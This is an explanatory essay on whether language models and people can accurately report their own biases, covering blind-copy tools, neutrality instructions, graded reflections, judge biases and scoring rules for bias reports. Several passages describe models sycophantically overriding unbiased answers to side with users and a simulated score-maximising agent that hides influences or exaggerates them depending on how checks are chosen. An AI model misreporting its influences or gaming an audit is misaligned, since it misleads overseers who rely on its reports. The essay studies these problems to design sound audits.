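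Some biases also reversed, which the averages don't show. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but when it tried to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

Christian and Mazor explain these failures by comparing them to *hindsight bias*, in which people who know how something turned out can't recover what they would have thought beforehand. A model told to ignore an applicant's race still has the race in its input, and has to estimate what its answer would have been without it. But the instructions changed the wording of the question as well as drawing attention to race and gender, and this may more simply explain some of the distance, since wording alone can shift a model's logits. A fairer comparison would add the same instruction to the blind version.

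### Letting a model ask a blind copy

Unlike a person, a model can query a copy of itself that has not been given the manager's remark. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and reading the reply. The copy received only what the model sent it.

The models used the tool inconsistently. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called its copy 30 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 24 per cent of the time. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it. The copies were also not always blind. In the calls it made under the instruction to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either, but it left in pronouns such as "she" 33 per cent of the time. Qwen left in such pronouns in 78 per cent of its calls under that instruction. Some calls left out the question the copy was supposed to answer.

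The researchers therefore wrote the blind prompts themselves and measured what each model did with the copy's answer. If the copy's answer is yes in 70 per cent of cases, and the model keeps 95 per cent of those yes answers and changes 10 per cent of the no answers to yes, the model's final answer will be yes in 69.5 per cent of cases (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10). The more often a model keeps the copy's answer, the closer it gets to the blind decision.

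Both models usually deferred. The differences between groups were no longer detectable, and the answers were closer to the blind ones than they were without any instruction. This was the best result of any method in the study, but it depends on someone removing the cue properly, which the models often failed to do themselves.

Blind copies also reduced sycophancy but did not remove it. The copy saw the two sides of a dispute labelled with random letters, which hid the side the user was on. GPT-4.1 still accepted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user (83 per cent of the time) than when it did not (76 per cent). For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent.

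Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer from a copy of themselves and overrode it more often when it went against the user. This shows that missing information can't fully explain the bias, but it doesn't establish that the models were knowingly sycophantic. The user's identity could have affected how convincing the copy's answer seemed, just as it affected the original decision. The practical advantage of using a copy is that anyone can read its answer and see when the model overrode it.

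### Telling a model to be neutral about itself

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, studied a bias cued by the model's own name. They asked models to assign one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, 94 per cent of its choices favoured GPT, by pairing GPT with a pleasant word or Gemini with an unpleasant one. When they told it that it was Gemini, fewer than 1 per cent did.

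The researchers then added an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's self-favouring choices fell from 94 to 84 per cent, and it sometimes refused to do the task. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 99 per cent.

The instruction did no better in more realistic decisions. The models rated job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on different models. Their ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 66.1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 64.9 per cent with it. The differences in ratings were usually less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, so they would matter mainly in close decisions.

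Leaving out the model's identity worked much better. Through OpenAI's programming interface, which gave GPT-4o no information about its identity, the model showed no significant preference between GPT and its rivals. It still paired words such as "me" with good words, but this tendency did not favour any company's product because the model had no name to connect with "me".

The neutrality instruction failed, and Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were not just playing the part of ChatGPT or Gemini, since a model playing a part should also be able to play an unbiased one. This is suggestive, but a model playing a part could also fail to act unbiased because it doesn't recognise its choices as biased.

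### Reflection steps in reasoning models

The models in these two studies mostly gave short answers without reasoning first. Reasoning models often reach an answer in their chain of thought and then check it, which might give them a better chance of catching a bias.

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that when models were told to review their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, the answers generally did not improve and sometimes got worse. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to reason at length. But in 2025, Liwei Kang and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that reflection after a model had reached an answer mostly confirmed that answer.

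Biases are probably harder to catch by reflecting than mathematical errors are. A model can check a sum by working it out differently, but when it rechecks a job application, the manager's remark is still in the prompt and can still influence the judgement. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's experiment, passing remarks changed the choices of reasoning models even though the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing.

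To find out whether a reflection step reduces bias, researchers would need the answer before the step, the answer after it and the answer without the cue. Suppose the screening model rechecks its 100 decisions and changes 8 of them. If 5 of the changes restore the decision it would have made without the remark and 3 move away from it, the number of affected decisions falls only from 16 to 14. Counting all 8 changes as corrections would overstate the improvement.

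### Changing what the reasoner sees

The most effective methods for models changed the input, either by removing the cue or by supplying a blind decision. Instructions that relied on a model to find and undo its own bias did little or made things worse. The evidence on people is similar but less direct. Telling people to be fair, use reason or take more time helped little, or helped less than the alternatives, while considering the opposite gave them something new to weigh.

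Employers can also limit a cue's influence by choosing their criteria in advance. Axt and To cite a hiring experiment in which committing to the criteria before seeing the candidates eliminated gender bias. A fixed formula goes further because it completely excludes a cue such as a manager's remark. In one university department, adding up applicants' grades, test scores and the quality of their previous university predicted their first-year performance better than professors' overall ratings did. But if one of a formula's criteria is unfair, that criterion will be applied to everyone.

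Hiding a cue may not work, because the rest of the file may still reveal it, as the pronouns did in the models' calls to their copies. Some cues are also relevant for one purpose and not for another, and Christian and Mazor point out that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact about someone. Finally, somebody has to suspect a cue before they can hide it, and a bias report can help with that even if it is only a good guess.

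Sometimes the cue can't be hidden from the reasoner. The doctor at the walk-in clinic had to listen to the patient, including his idea that a laxative would help. A colleague who examined the patient without hearing that idea would have been the closest equivalent to a blind copy. But the doctor was working alone near closing time, so the best option was probably to ask what else could cause the same symptoms.

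## Whether graders can tell a real reflection from a fluent one

Teachers have graded reflections for decades, especially in medicine, teaching and social work, usually with only the student's text to go on. Trained graders often agree about how good a reflection is, but this is weak evidence that the reflection is accurate. Language models increasingly grade text too, and their scores can change with a text's style even when its content barely changes.

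### The REFLECT rubric

In 2012, Wald, Borkan and colleagues, in *Fostering and Evaluating Reflective Capacity in Medical Education*, published a scoring guide called REFLECT, which they had developed at Brown University's medical school. It has four levels:

- *Habitual action*: the student reports facts or vague impressions.
- *Thoughtful action*: the student describes the event in more detail but doesn't reflect on it.
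- *Reflection*: the student tries to understand, question or analyse the event.
- *Critical reflection*: the student explores and critiques their assumptions, values, beliefs or biases, and the consequences of what they did.

Graders also judge how present the writer seems, how fully they describe a conflict or dilemma, how they deal with emotions, and how well they analyse what happened. They then choose an overall level and defend it with examples from the text. They must not "read between the lines".

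Wald and colleagues illustrate this with an essay by a third-year student. A patient with asthma had been using her two medicines the wrong way round, taking the daily one only during attacks. The student silently blamed the patient, but the doctor blamed himself for explaining badly. The student wrote that she was embarrassed to think she "might have written her off as someone who just didn't care".

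Wald and colleagues call this sentence an "authentic revelation" and give the essay the top level for presence because of its "authentic voice". The student may well have been sincere, but her sentence is about what she might have done if her mentor had not been there. Wald and colleagues had only her story to judge by, and it could not show whether she would have done it.

They measured agreement with an *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of score variation that comes from differences between essays rather than disagreement between graders. For a single grader, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.75 over five trials and was 0.63 in the last and largest, which used 60 essays. They recommend REFLECT for feedback rather than grades, partly because grading might encourage formulaic reflections.

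Moniz, Arntfield and colleagues (2015), in *Considerations in the use of reflective writing for student assessment*, tested whether REFLECT could be used to grade students. Four trained graders scored four pieces of writing by each of 107 medical students. Agreement among the graders was fair, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) of 0.72 to 0.82. But a student's score on one piece poorly predicted their score on the next (correlation 0.23).

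Averaging over more pieces gives a more stable score. If *r* is the correlation between single pieces, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* pieces:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.23, four pieces give a reliability of 0.54, which is what Moniz and colleagues found, and 14 pieces give 0.81. They conclude that a meaningful score would require about 14 pieces per student, each read by four or five graders. With four graders, that is 56 readings per student.

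The graders did not necessarily make mistakes, since a student might reflect well on one patient and badly on another. But a single grade would then be poor evidence of how well the student generally reflects. The scores also had almost no relationship with the students' results in a practical clinical exam (a correlation of 0.13). This gives little support to the idea that reflective students are better with patients, although the exam did not measure how accurately students knew their own biases.

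### Why graders can agree and be wrong

Graders will agree if they respond to the same features of a text, even if those features are unrelated to accuracy. In the example of the 100 job applications, the model accepted 62 candidates when the manager's remark was present, and the remark caused 14 of those acceptances. Suppose the model picks 31 of the 62 files at random and adds a moving confession that the remark swayed it. On the other 31, it writes that it relied only on qualifications.

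The graders agree perfectly if they all give the confessions high marks and the other notes low marks. But on average, the remark caused 7 of the acceptances with a confession and 7 of those without one, so the marks don't help tell which notes are true.

Training can increase agreement by narrowing the evidence that graders use. The rule against reading between the lines protects students from a grader's hunches, but it also requires a grader who doubts a confession to ignore that doubt unless something in the text supports it.

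### Two students with the same report

De la Croix and Veen (2018), in *The reflective zombie*, imagine two medical students who hand in identical reflective reports and both get an A−. The students also have the same IQ, average grades and answers on a questionnaire about reflection, but one of them really reflected and the other only pretended to. The philosopher David Chalmers had used a similar thought experiment about consciousness, in which a "zombie" is physically identical to a person but has no experiences.

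The argument holds if a score depends only on the report and the questionnaire. The two students must then get the same score under any rubric. The questionnaire does not separate them because both would say yes to an item such as "I take a close look at my own habits of thinking".

De la Croix and Veen suggest that reflective goals "might be better left unassessed". But they think a teacher could probably tell the two students apart in a ten-minute conversation. If so, teachers can assess reflection, but not from the report alone. De la Croix and Veen offer no test of this, and a student who can fake a report may be able to fake a conversation too.

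Identical reports are also an extreme case. Students who pretend may usually write vaguer reports than students who reflect, in which case the text would be some evidence of reflection, though perhaps not much. Suppose half of a class pretends, and 70 per cent of the students who reflected get an A−, compared with 60 per cent of those who pretended. An A− then raises the chance that a student reflected from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

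The argument is less of a threat to the scoring of bias reports, because a rerun can show whether a report is true, however the reasoner arrived at it. Suppose two models attach the same note to an application, saying that the manager's remark swayed them. A grader who reads only the notes has to give them the same mark, but reruns might show that only one of the notes is true.

That is enough for an employer who wants to remove the bias, but a teacher who wants students to learn to reflect also needs to know how they arrived at their reports.

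### Performing for the grader

Students who want good marks have to work out what graders like. The subtitle of Macfarlane and Gourlay's *The reflection game* (2009), "Enacting the penitent self", suggests a student who confesses a fault because the exercise calls for it. De la Croix and Veen cite a study of medical students with a blunter title, "They liked it if you said you cried".

Grading can also make students hide their faults. *Reflective writing as summative assessment in higher education* (Ross, Bohlmann and Marren, 2024) reviewed 22 studies of reflective writing that counted towards a grade. One discussed students who wrote to the rubric instead of reflecting deeply. Another reported that students were afraid of confessing too much and looking inadequate. Graders therefore can't correct for insincere reflections by distrusting every confession, because some students will have confessed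 too little.

Ross and colleagues also found that students tended to write better reflections when teachers gave them clear criteria, examples and feedback. The students may have learned to reflect better, or they may have learned what a good reflection looks like, and either would raise their marks.

In 1998, after many years of studying reflection in writing courses, Kathleen Blake Yancey concluded that "no one really knows what we reward in reflection". Ratto Parks (2023) quotes her in *What Do We Reward in Reflection?* and argues that the field has made little progress on the question since.

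### Evidence that flattery does not pay

Graders may reward students for praising the teacher or for describing themselves in an appealing way. Pruchnic, Barton and colleagues (2021) tested this at a large American university in *The Effects of Student-Fashioning and Teacher-Pleasing*. They first looked at 259 reflective essays and found such remarks in 97. Students called themselves bad writers in 43 essays and good writers in 17. They praised the teacher in 37 and criticised the teacher in none.

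For the main experiment, the researchers copied 136 essays that had no such remarks and inserted sentences like "I am not the best writer" or "I had a wonderful teacher" into the copies. Ten instructors, in two teams of five, scored the essays from 1 to 6 for reflection and for writing. The inserted sentences had no significant effect on either score and accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation.

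This is good evidence that trained graders can resist crude flattery, but the conditions made that easier. Their trainer told them to score only what the rubric described, which for reflection was argument and evidence. "I am an adept writer" contains neither, so a grader who followed the rubric had no reason to reward it. The experiment did not include a detailed but invented story about overcoming a weakness, which would have counted as evidence.

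The average may also hide opposite reactions. One grader in the project said, "I hate it when they praise the teacher", but others may have enjoyed it. In an earlier study that Pruchnic and colleagues describe, a strong opening letter led some graders to score a whole portfolio higher even though the later work was worse.

The graders in the 2021 experiment saw only three paragraphs of each essay, so they could not check what the students claimed. Teachers who have a student's drafts can check more of those claims. Pruchnic and colleagues mention a 2018 study that compared students' reflective memos with their revisions. It found that some students who told teachers what they wanted to hear had in fact made the progress they described.

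Fluent prose alone may not impress trained graders. Wald and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found no significant relationship between how well medical students wrote and how reflective their writing was. But a student can invent a reflection in plain prose, so this isn't evidence that the graders could spot a false one.

### Agreement about kinds of sentence

To clarify what graders reward, Ratto Parks classified every sentence of a reflection by the kind of knowledge it expresses. *Declarative* sentences are about the writer and the task, such as "I was very overwhelmed by that paper." *Procedural* sentences describe how the writer carried out a particular assignment. *Conditional* sentences explain when and why a method works, such as a student's comment that choosing an audience determines the voice and content of a piece.

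Ratto Parks trained two experienced writing teachers to use the index, and all three classified 289 sentences from seven students. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifications depended heavily on context. When Ratto Parks reclassified sentences after shuffling them out of their original order, her agreement with her own earlier classifications fell from 0.98 to 0.60.

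This is impressive agreement about what kind of claim a sentence makes, although the sample was small and the index's creator had trained the graders. It is not evidence that the claims are true. A student who never thought about audience could copy the sentence about choosing an audience, and graders would classify it the same way.

A similar index could still help with bias reports. Before testing a report, graders have to find the sentences that name a cue, a decision and a direction, and separate them from general remarks about fairness. Trained readers could probably agree on which sentences those are. They would then need a rerun or other outside evidence to decide whether the claims were correct.

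### Language models as graders

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much hedging changes the score a model gives to the same content. It used 100 job-interview questions, each with two answers containing the same information, one of which included hedging phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". On a five-point scale, seven models gave the hedged answers an average of 2.61 and the direct answers 3.28, so hedging lowered the score by about 20 per cent.

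The models also described the candidates differently. Llama 70B praised the clarity of the direct answers in 8 of 11 interviews and never praised the clarity of the hedged ones. It credited candidates with at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of 11 interviews with direct answers and 2 of 11 with hedged answers.

This is evidence against the idea that humble wording always helps. However, the models were mostly small, and the interviews were all for software jobs, where candidates are supposed to sound competent. A grader looking for self-criticism might react differently to the same phrases.

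The preference for confident writing also appears in newer models. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite 504 machine-learning papers to sound more or less confident while making the same scientific claims. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed them and consistently favoured the confident versions. Rewriting the papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers had a smaller effect that varied by model.

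The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. The confident versions differed much less from the originals, with 3.2 emphatic expressions per 1,000 words instead of 1.9. The gap in scores may therefore come more from a penalty for hedging than from a reward for emphasis.

In a bias report, hedging is often part of the content. "The remark may have swayed me" makes a weaker claim than "The remark swayed me", and is more honest if the reasoner isn't sure. A screening model with evidence only of its general tendency should put the chance that the remark caused a given acceptance at 23 per cent. If its grader penalizes hedging, the model will score higher by confidently admitting or denying the influence, although either answer would overstate the evidence.

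Some phrases make a text look more thoughtful without adding any content. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases such as "wait, let me think" significantly affected the verdicts of reasoning models acting as judges, an effect it calls "superficial reflection bias". Asking the models to reflect on their own verdicts reduced the judging biases in the study by at most 16 per cent.

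*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a test for this bias. The researchers show a model two answers, the better one first, with "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between them. The phrase gives no reason to prefer the second answer, so a model that switches to it has responded to the appearance of thought. A reflection on bias is likely to contain many such phrases, whether or not the writer has done any thinking.

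Formatting affects model graders too. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models preferred markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose between 73 and 97 per cent of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown version 57 per cent of the time. The effect of length is harder to test because a longer version needs extra words, and a grader may be reacting to the quality of those words rather than to the length.

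Model graders can also agree about what a text is like but disagree about what to reward. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which home-workout plan was better, though all 19 found the same plan more specific. Across the study, when two models preferred different responses, they still agreed on about 86 per cent of the attributes.

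They agreed much less often on factual accuracy, at 64 per cent, where chance would give about 50 per cent. So two model graders might easily agree on which of two reflections is more self-critical, but not on which is more accurate.

Cao and colleagues also adjusted how much weight each attribute had in a model's verdicts to make them better match a set of reference judgements. This raised average agreement from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. An employer could adjust a grader of bias reports in the same way, but would need reference judgements that identify the true reports. If those judgements came from people who liked remorseful prose, the adjusted grader would give such prose higher scores too.

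None of these experiments asked models to grade reflections on bias. Researchers could test this with pairs of job applications, one where the manager's remark changed the decision and one where it did not. They could attach the same confession to both, once in plain words and once with a lot of remorse. Comparing grades between the plain and remorseful versions would show the effect of style, while comparing them between the two applications would show the effect of truth. Graders can't tell whether a confession is true from the confession alone, so the researchers would also have to provide the application or the results of a rerun.

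### What a scoring scheme has to prevent

Suppose the employer asks the screening model to reflect on each of its 100 decisions. A grader gives one mark to a reflection that names a bias, half a mark to one that admits to bias in general terms, and nothing to one that reports no bias. The remark changed 16 of the decisions.

| What the model writes | Marks | Correct reports about the remark |
|---|---|---|
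| A general disclaimer on every file | 50 | None, since it makes no claim about the remark |
| "The remark swayed me" on every file | 100 | 16 |
| An accurate report on every file | 16 | 100 |

The general disclaimer gets more than three times as many marks as the accurate reports. A statement like "My training may have given me biases that I am not aware of" is true of almost any model and consistent with any decision, so a model can write it without risk. It also gives the employer nothing to test or correct.

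A model can score even higher by inventing faults. The model that confesses every time makes 84 false confessions and loses no marks for them. These can do harm if the employer acts on them, for example by reversing sound decisions. A model could also confess to a different bias on each file, which would look more thoughtful than repeating one and be harder to check.

The accurate model comes last because it gets no credit for the 84 files on which it correctly reports that the remark made no difference. De la Croix and Veen raise the same problem about a student who reflects and concludes that "everything is fine just the way it is". REFLECT includes an outcome called *confirmatory learning*, for students whose existing views survive scrutiny. But students can reach it only through the critical reflection level, where graders look for a full account of a dilemma and a challenge to the writer's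 assumptions. A student who checked carefully and found little to criticise may have trouble reaching that level.

Giving one mark for each correct report would put the accurate model first, with 100 marks. But a model that denied the remark's influence on every file without examining anything would get 84, so a scoring rule also has to avoid rewarding automatic denials.

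## How to score a claim about one's own bias

Automatic denials can score well partly because a plain yes or no leaves out how sure the model is. An employer can instead ask, "What is the probability that your decision on this file would change if we removed the remark?" The employer can then rerun the file without the remark and score the stated probability against the result, much as meteorologists score forecasts of rain.

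### The Brier score

In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For a claim about bias, the outcome is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. A prediction of 60 per cent gets a penalty of 0.16 if the decision changes, because (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and 0.36 if it stays the same. The *Brier score* is the average penalty, so lower is better.

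Suppose the model believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*. Then:

expected penalty = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term *q*(1 − *q*) does not depend on the model's answer, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the model scores best by stating the probability it believes. A formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*, and it is *strictly* proper if every other answer scores worse, as here. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the theory from work in the 1950s to a general account by Gneiting and Raftery in 2007.

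Similar scoring rules can reward dishonesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability *p* and the outcome, rather than the square of that difference, the expected penalty would be *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), where *q* is the model's actual estimate. For any *q* below one half, this is lowest when *p* is zero, so a model that estimated a 23 per cent chance of having been swayed would minimise its expected penalty by reporting zero.

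*AlphaBet* (2026), which is about training models to forecast events, has a subtler example. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is strictly proper, but it has no lower bound, so developers may treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A model that is 99.95 per cent sure then scores better by reporting 100 per cent, because it gains a little if right and loses nothing extra if wrong. The Brier score is bounded, so it doesn't need such a floor.

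Pass marks can also reward misreporting. If the employer pays a bonus only for penalties below 0.01, a model that estimates a probability of 23 per cent never earns the bonus by reporting that figure, but can expect to earn it 77 per cent of the time by reporting 5 per cent.

The reasoner also has to know the scoring rule. One prompt in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tells the model that its loss will be the squared difference between its estimate and the true outcome, then asks for its best estimate. Even then, a proper score only gives the model a reason to report honestly, and can't help it report biases it doesn't know it has.

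### Scores for the 100 applications

The remark changed 16 of the 100 decisions, so a natural baseline is to say 16 per cent every time. This costs 0.84² on the 16 changed files and 0.16² on the other 84, for a Brier score of 0.134. The *skill score* measures improvement on that baseline:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / baseline Brier score)

Suppose the model's forecasts partly separate the files that change from those that don't. It assigns a 60 per cent chance of change to 20 files, 12 of which change, and a 5 per cent chance to the other 80, of which 4 change. The penalties add up to 4.8 on the 20 files (12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36) and 3.8 on the 80 (4 × 0.9025 + 76 × 0.0025). The average penalty over all 100 files is 0.086, which is 36 per cent lower than the baseline's, so the skill is 0.36.

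| What the model states | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on 20 files, 5% on 80 | 0.086 | 0.36 |
| 90% on the same 20 files, 0% on the 80 | 0.106 | 0.21 |
| 16% on every file | 0.134 | 0 |
| 0% on every file | 0.160 | −0.19 |
| 50% on every file | 0.250 | −0.86 |
| 90% on every file | 0.682 | −4.07 |

A model that reports bias on every file now gets the lowest score. One that never reports bias loses far fewer points because it is right 84 times, but it still scores below the baseline. A general disclaimer such as "My training may have given me biases" contains no probability. The employer can require one, or score the disclaimer as if it gave the average rate, which earns zero points.

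The model that gives 90 and 0 per cent sorts the files as well as the one that gives 60 and 5, but it loses almost half of its skill because it exaggerates. Hedging improves the score here when the doubt is real, whereas the model graders in earlier studies marked it down.

A forecaster can show some skill without any self-knowledge. Anyone who has seen the overall results knows that the remark caused 14 of the 62 acceptances and 2 of the 38 rejections. Forecasting 23 per cent for every acceptance and 5 per cent for every rejection scores 0.127, a skill of 0.05. To test whether the model's forecasts reflect self-knowledge, the employer should have an outsider forecast the same reruns from the same files and use the outsider's score as the baseline.

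A hundred files is also a small sample. If the batch was random, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's skill of 0.36 would run from 0.05 to 0.67. The employer should preferably take the baseline rate from an earlier batch, so that the decisions it is scoring don't affect the baseline.

An honest forecast also has to allow for decisions that change by chance on a rerun. Rerunning some files with the remark left in shows how often that happens. If 5 per cent of those decisions change, then forecasting that 5 per cent will change when the remark is removed amounts to denying that the remark had any influence.

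### Scoring several cues at once

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Brier score to reports about several parts of a prompt. A model answers a question and rates how important each part was, from 0 to 1. The researchers then replace one part at a time, usually with three different replacements, and record the share of replacements that change the answer. They average the squared differences between the ratings and these shares, then subtract the average from 1, so a perfect report scores 1.

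In their illustration, a manager has to fill a job in which punctuality matters. One candidate, a white man with three years' experience, is on time. The other, a Black woman, has two years more experience than he does but turns up five minutes late. The model picks the man and gives these ratings.

| Part of the prompt | Model's rating | Share of replacements that change the answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
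| Identity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Experience | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The penalties average 0.20, so the report scores 0.80. That is not a strong score, because a model that rated every part 0.5 would get no penalty above 0.25 and so would score at least 0.75 on any question.

Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 200 questions from each of four datasets. The average score was 0.965 on school mathematics, where changing a number usually changes the answer, 0.783 on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, 0.709 on questions about social bias, and 0.458 on common-sense questions. On the last two datasets, the models' reports scored worse on average than rating everything 0.5 would have. Zhang and colleagues don't give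 a skill score, but their results show why one is useful.

The wording of the question may explain part of the poor results. The prompt asked how important each part was, and a model could reasonably call lateness important even if removing it would not have changed the answer. Asking how likely the answer was to change if a part were removed would have matched the test better.

A part of the prompt can also affect the answer without being a source of bias. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, Helen does badly on the mathematics in a job interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers that John is good at mathematics and rates gender 0, but replacing the gender details changes its answer. Zhang and colleagues treat this as hiding a demographic influence. However, their usual replacement swaps the two people's identities. This may also swap who did well, in which case the answer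 should change.

### Reports in the reasoner's own words

Most reflections are open-ended, with no list of cues to rate. An auditor can score one by removing each cue it names and rerunning the model to see whether its decision changes. If the model writes that the manager's remark and the candidate's hobbies swayed it, the auditor reruns it once without the remark and once without the hobbies. "I was drawn to her energy" gets no credit because it names nothing the auditor can remove.

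If the auditor tested only the cues a report names, a model could score well by naming one obvious influence and omitting the rest. The auditor therefore also needs a separate list of cues to test. Suppose the list has 20 cues, and 4 of them change the decision on a particular file. The report's *precision* is the share of the cues it names that change the decision, and its *recall* is the share of the 4 cues that it names.

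| Report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names 5 cues, 2 of which mattered | 40% | 50% |
| Names all 20 cues | 20% | 100% |
| Names 1 cue, which mattered | 100% | 25% |

Neither figure is enough alone, since a model can get perfect recall by reporting every possible bias, or perfect precision by reporting very few. Recall also depends on which cues are on the test list. A model might report every cue that mattered on an easy list and still miss an influence that nobody tested, so it makes sense to compare reasoners only on the same list.

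The auditor should choose the list, and the reasoner shouldn't know it in advance. A model that knew the list could recite it, or guard against those 20 cues while still being swayed by others. Candidates can come from other models' confessions or from automated searches like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues. Some entries should be decoys, such as the file's reference number. The auditor has to replace the list from time to time because each round of feedback reveals part of it.

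Marks for naming cues also determine how confident a model must be before it should name one. Suppose it gains one mark for naming a cue that mattered and loses *m* marks for naming one that did not. If it thinks the chance that a cue mattered is *q*, it expects to gain by naming the cue only if *q* is above *m*/(1 + *m*). When *m* is 1, the model should not name a cue that has less than a 50 per cent chance of having mattered. Lowering *m* to a quarter reduces the threshold to 20 per cent, so the model should then name a remark that had a 23 per cent chance of having swayed it.

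Asking for probabilities avoids this all-or-nothing choice. After the model has submitted its open-ended report, the auditor can show it the full list, decoys included, and ask for a probability for each cue. The report has to come first because the list reveals the cues. The report measures what the model identified unprompted, and the Brier score on the probabilities measures what it can report once the cues are named.

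### Choosing which reports to check

Reruns cost money, and Zhang and colleagues needed roughly 14,000 calls per model to cover 800 questions with three replacements for each part of the prompt. Their main finding is that checking only the influences a model says were important, as an employer with a limited budget might, rewards the model for not mentioning influences.

If a part of the prompt changes the answer half the time, an accurate rating of 0.5 still gets an average penalty of 0.083 from chance alone, because three reruns can't come out at exactly one half. If nobody checks the parts that a model rates at 0, a false rating of 0 gets no penalty. Nor does a false denial if the employer reruns only the job applications on which the model reports being swayed. The Brier score is still strictly proper for each report it covers, but the model's own answers now determine which reports it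 covers.

The researchers used real test results from 4,000 cases to compute the best strategy for an imaginary agent that cared only about its score.

| How the checker picks parts to test | Rated correctly | Falsely rated 0 | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the agent's ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus for each reported part it tests | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
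| Regardless of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 63.1 per cent in the first row overstates the agent's honesty. Those parts are probably the ones that had no influence, where 0 is the right answer, so the agent seems to have hidden nearly all the parts that did. The bonus, meant to encourage disclosure, made the agent report influences that did not exist.

The remedy is to choose at random which reports to check. Suppose the employer draws 25 of the 100 files after the model has submitted all its forecasts. Every forecast has the same one-in-four chance of being checked, so the model still does best by forecasting honestly, and only a quarter of the files need checking. But 25 files are too few to measure the model's skill reliably. The model with a skill of 0.36 beats the baseline by 0.048 points per file, and with 25 files the margin of error on that figure would be about 0.08.

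An employer may still want to check confessions more closely, since they point to problems it could fix. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving part of the budget for checks made regardless of the report. In their simulation, reserving 10 per cent restored correct ratings for about 98 per cent of parts. The share needed varies with the case. With five parts that each change the answer half the time, and three reruns per check, their formula requires reserving more than 25 per cent to make honesty better than complete silence.

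Another solution is to weight the penalties. If the employer randomly checks 10 per cent of denials and 50 per cent of confessions, it can multiply the penalties for denials by 10 and those for confessions by 2. Each report's expected penalty is then the same as if the employer had checked them all. But a few heavily weighted denials can dominate the total.

Real models responded to these incentives mainly when the researchers spelled them out. The five models were given a list of possible reports with the expected reward for each and told to pick the highest. They almost always chose silence under the first rule in the table and honesty under the last, which shows little more than that they can pick the largest number. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, they chose the honest report much less often. A model trained for many rounds on such a score might learn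 the strategy without working out the rewards.

### A separate score for the decision

Suppose a model accepts every candidate the manager likes and rejects everyone else, whatever their qualifications, and removing the remark changes all 100 decisions. If the model reports "100 per cent" every time, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0 even though it is useless as a recruiter.

A perfectly fair model that says "0 per cent" every time gets the same score. An employer therefore can't choose a model using the report score alone, and also needs a score for the models' decisions.

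If a single total determines the model's reward, the relative weight of the two scores matters. Suppose the total penalty is the Brier score plus *w* times the share of decisions that the remark changes. The model in the running example gets 0.086 + 0.16*w*, and the one that always follows the manager gets *w*. If *w* is below about 0.10, the second model gets the lower penalty, and a developer who trained on that total would encourage bias because bias is easy to predict.

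Forecasters can face this temptation whenever their forecasts affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.25. The forecaster can cut this to 0.19 by misstating what would happen under one option, which steers the decision towards another option whose outcome is easier to predict. A model that also makes the decision has even more control.

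Counting changed decisions is not enough for the second score either. A model that accepts all 100 candidates can truthfully say that the remark doesn't change its decisions. To detect such a model, the employer needs an outside measure of who deserved an interview, such as ratings by experts who saw only the qualifications.

### Checking a reflection against a graded record

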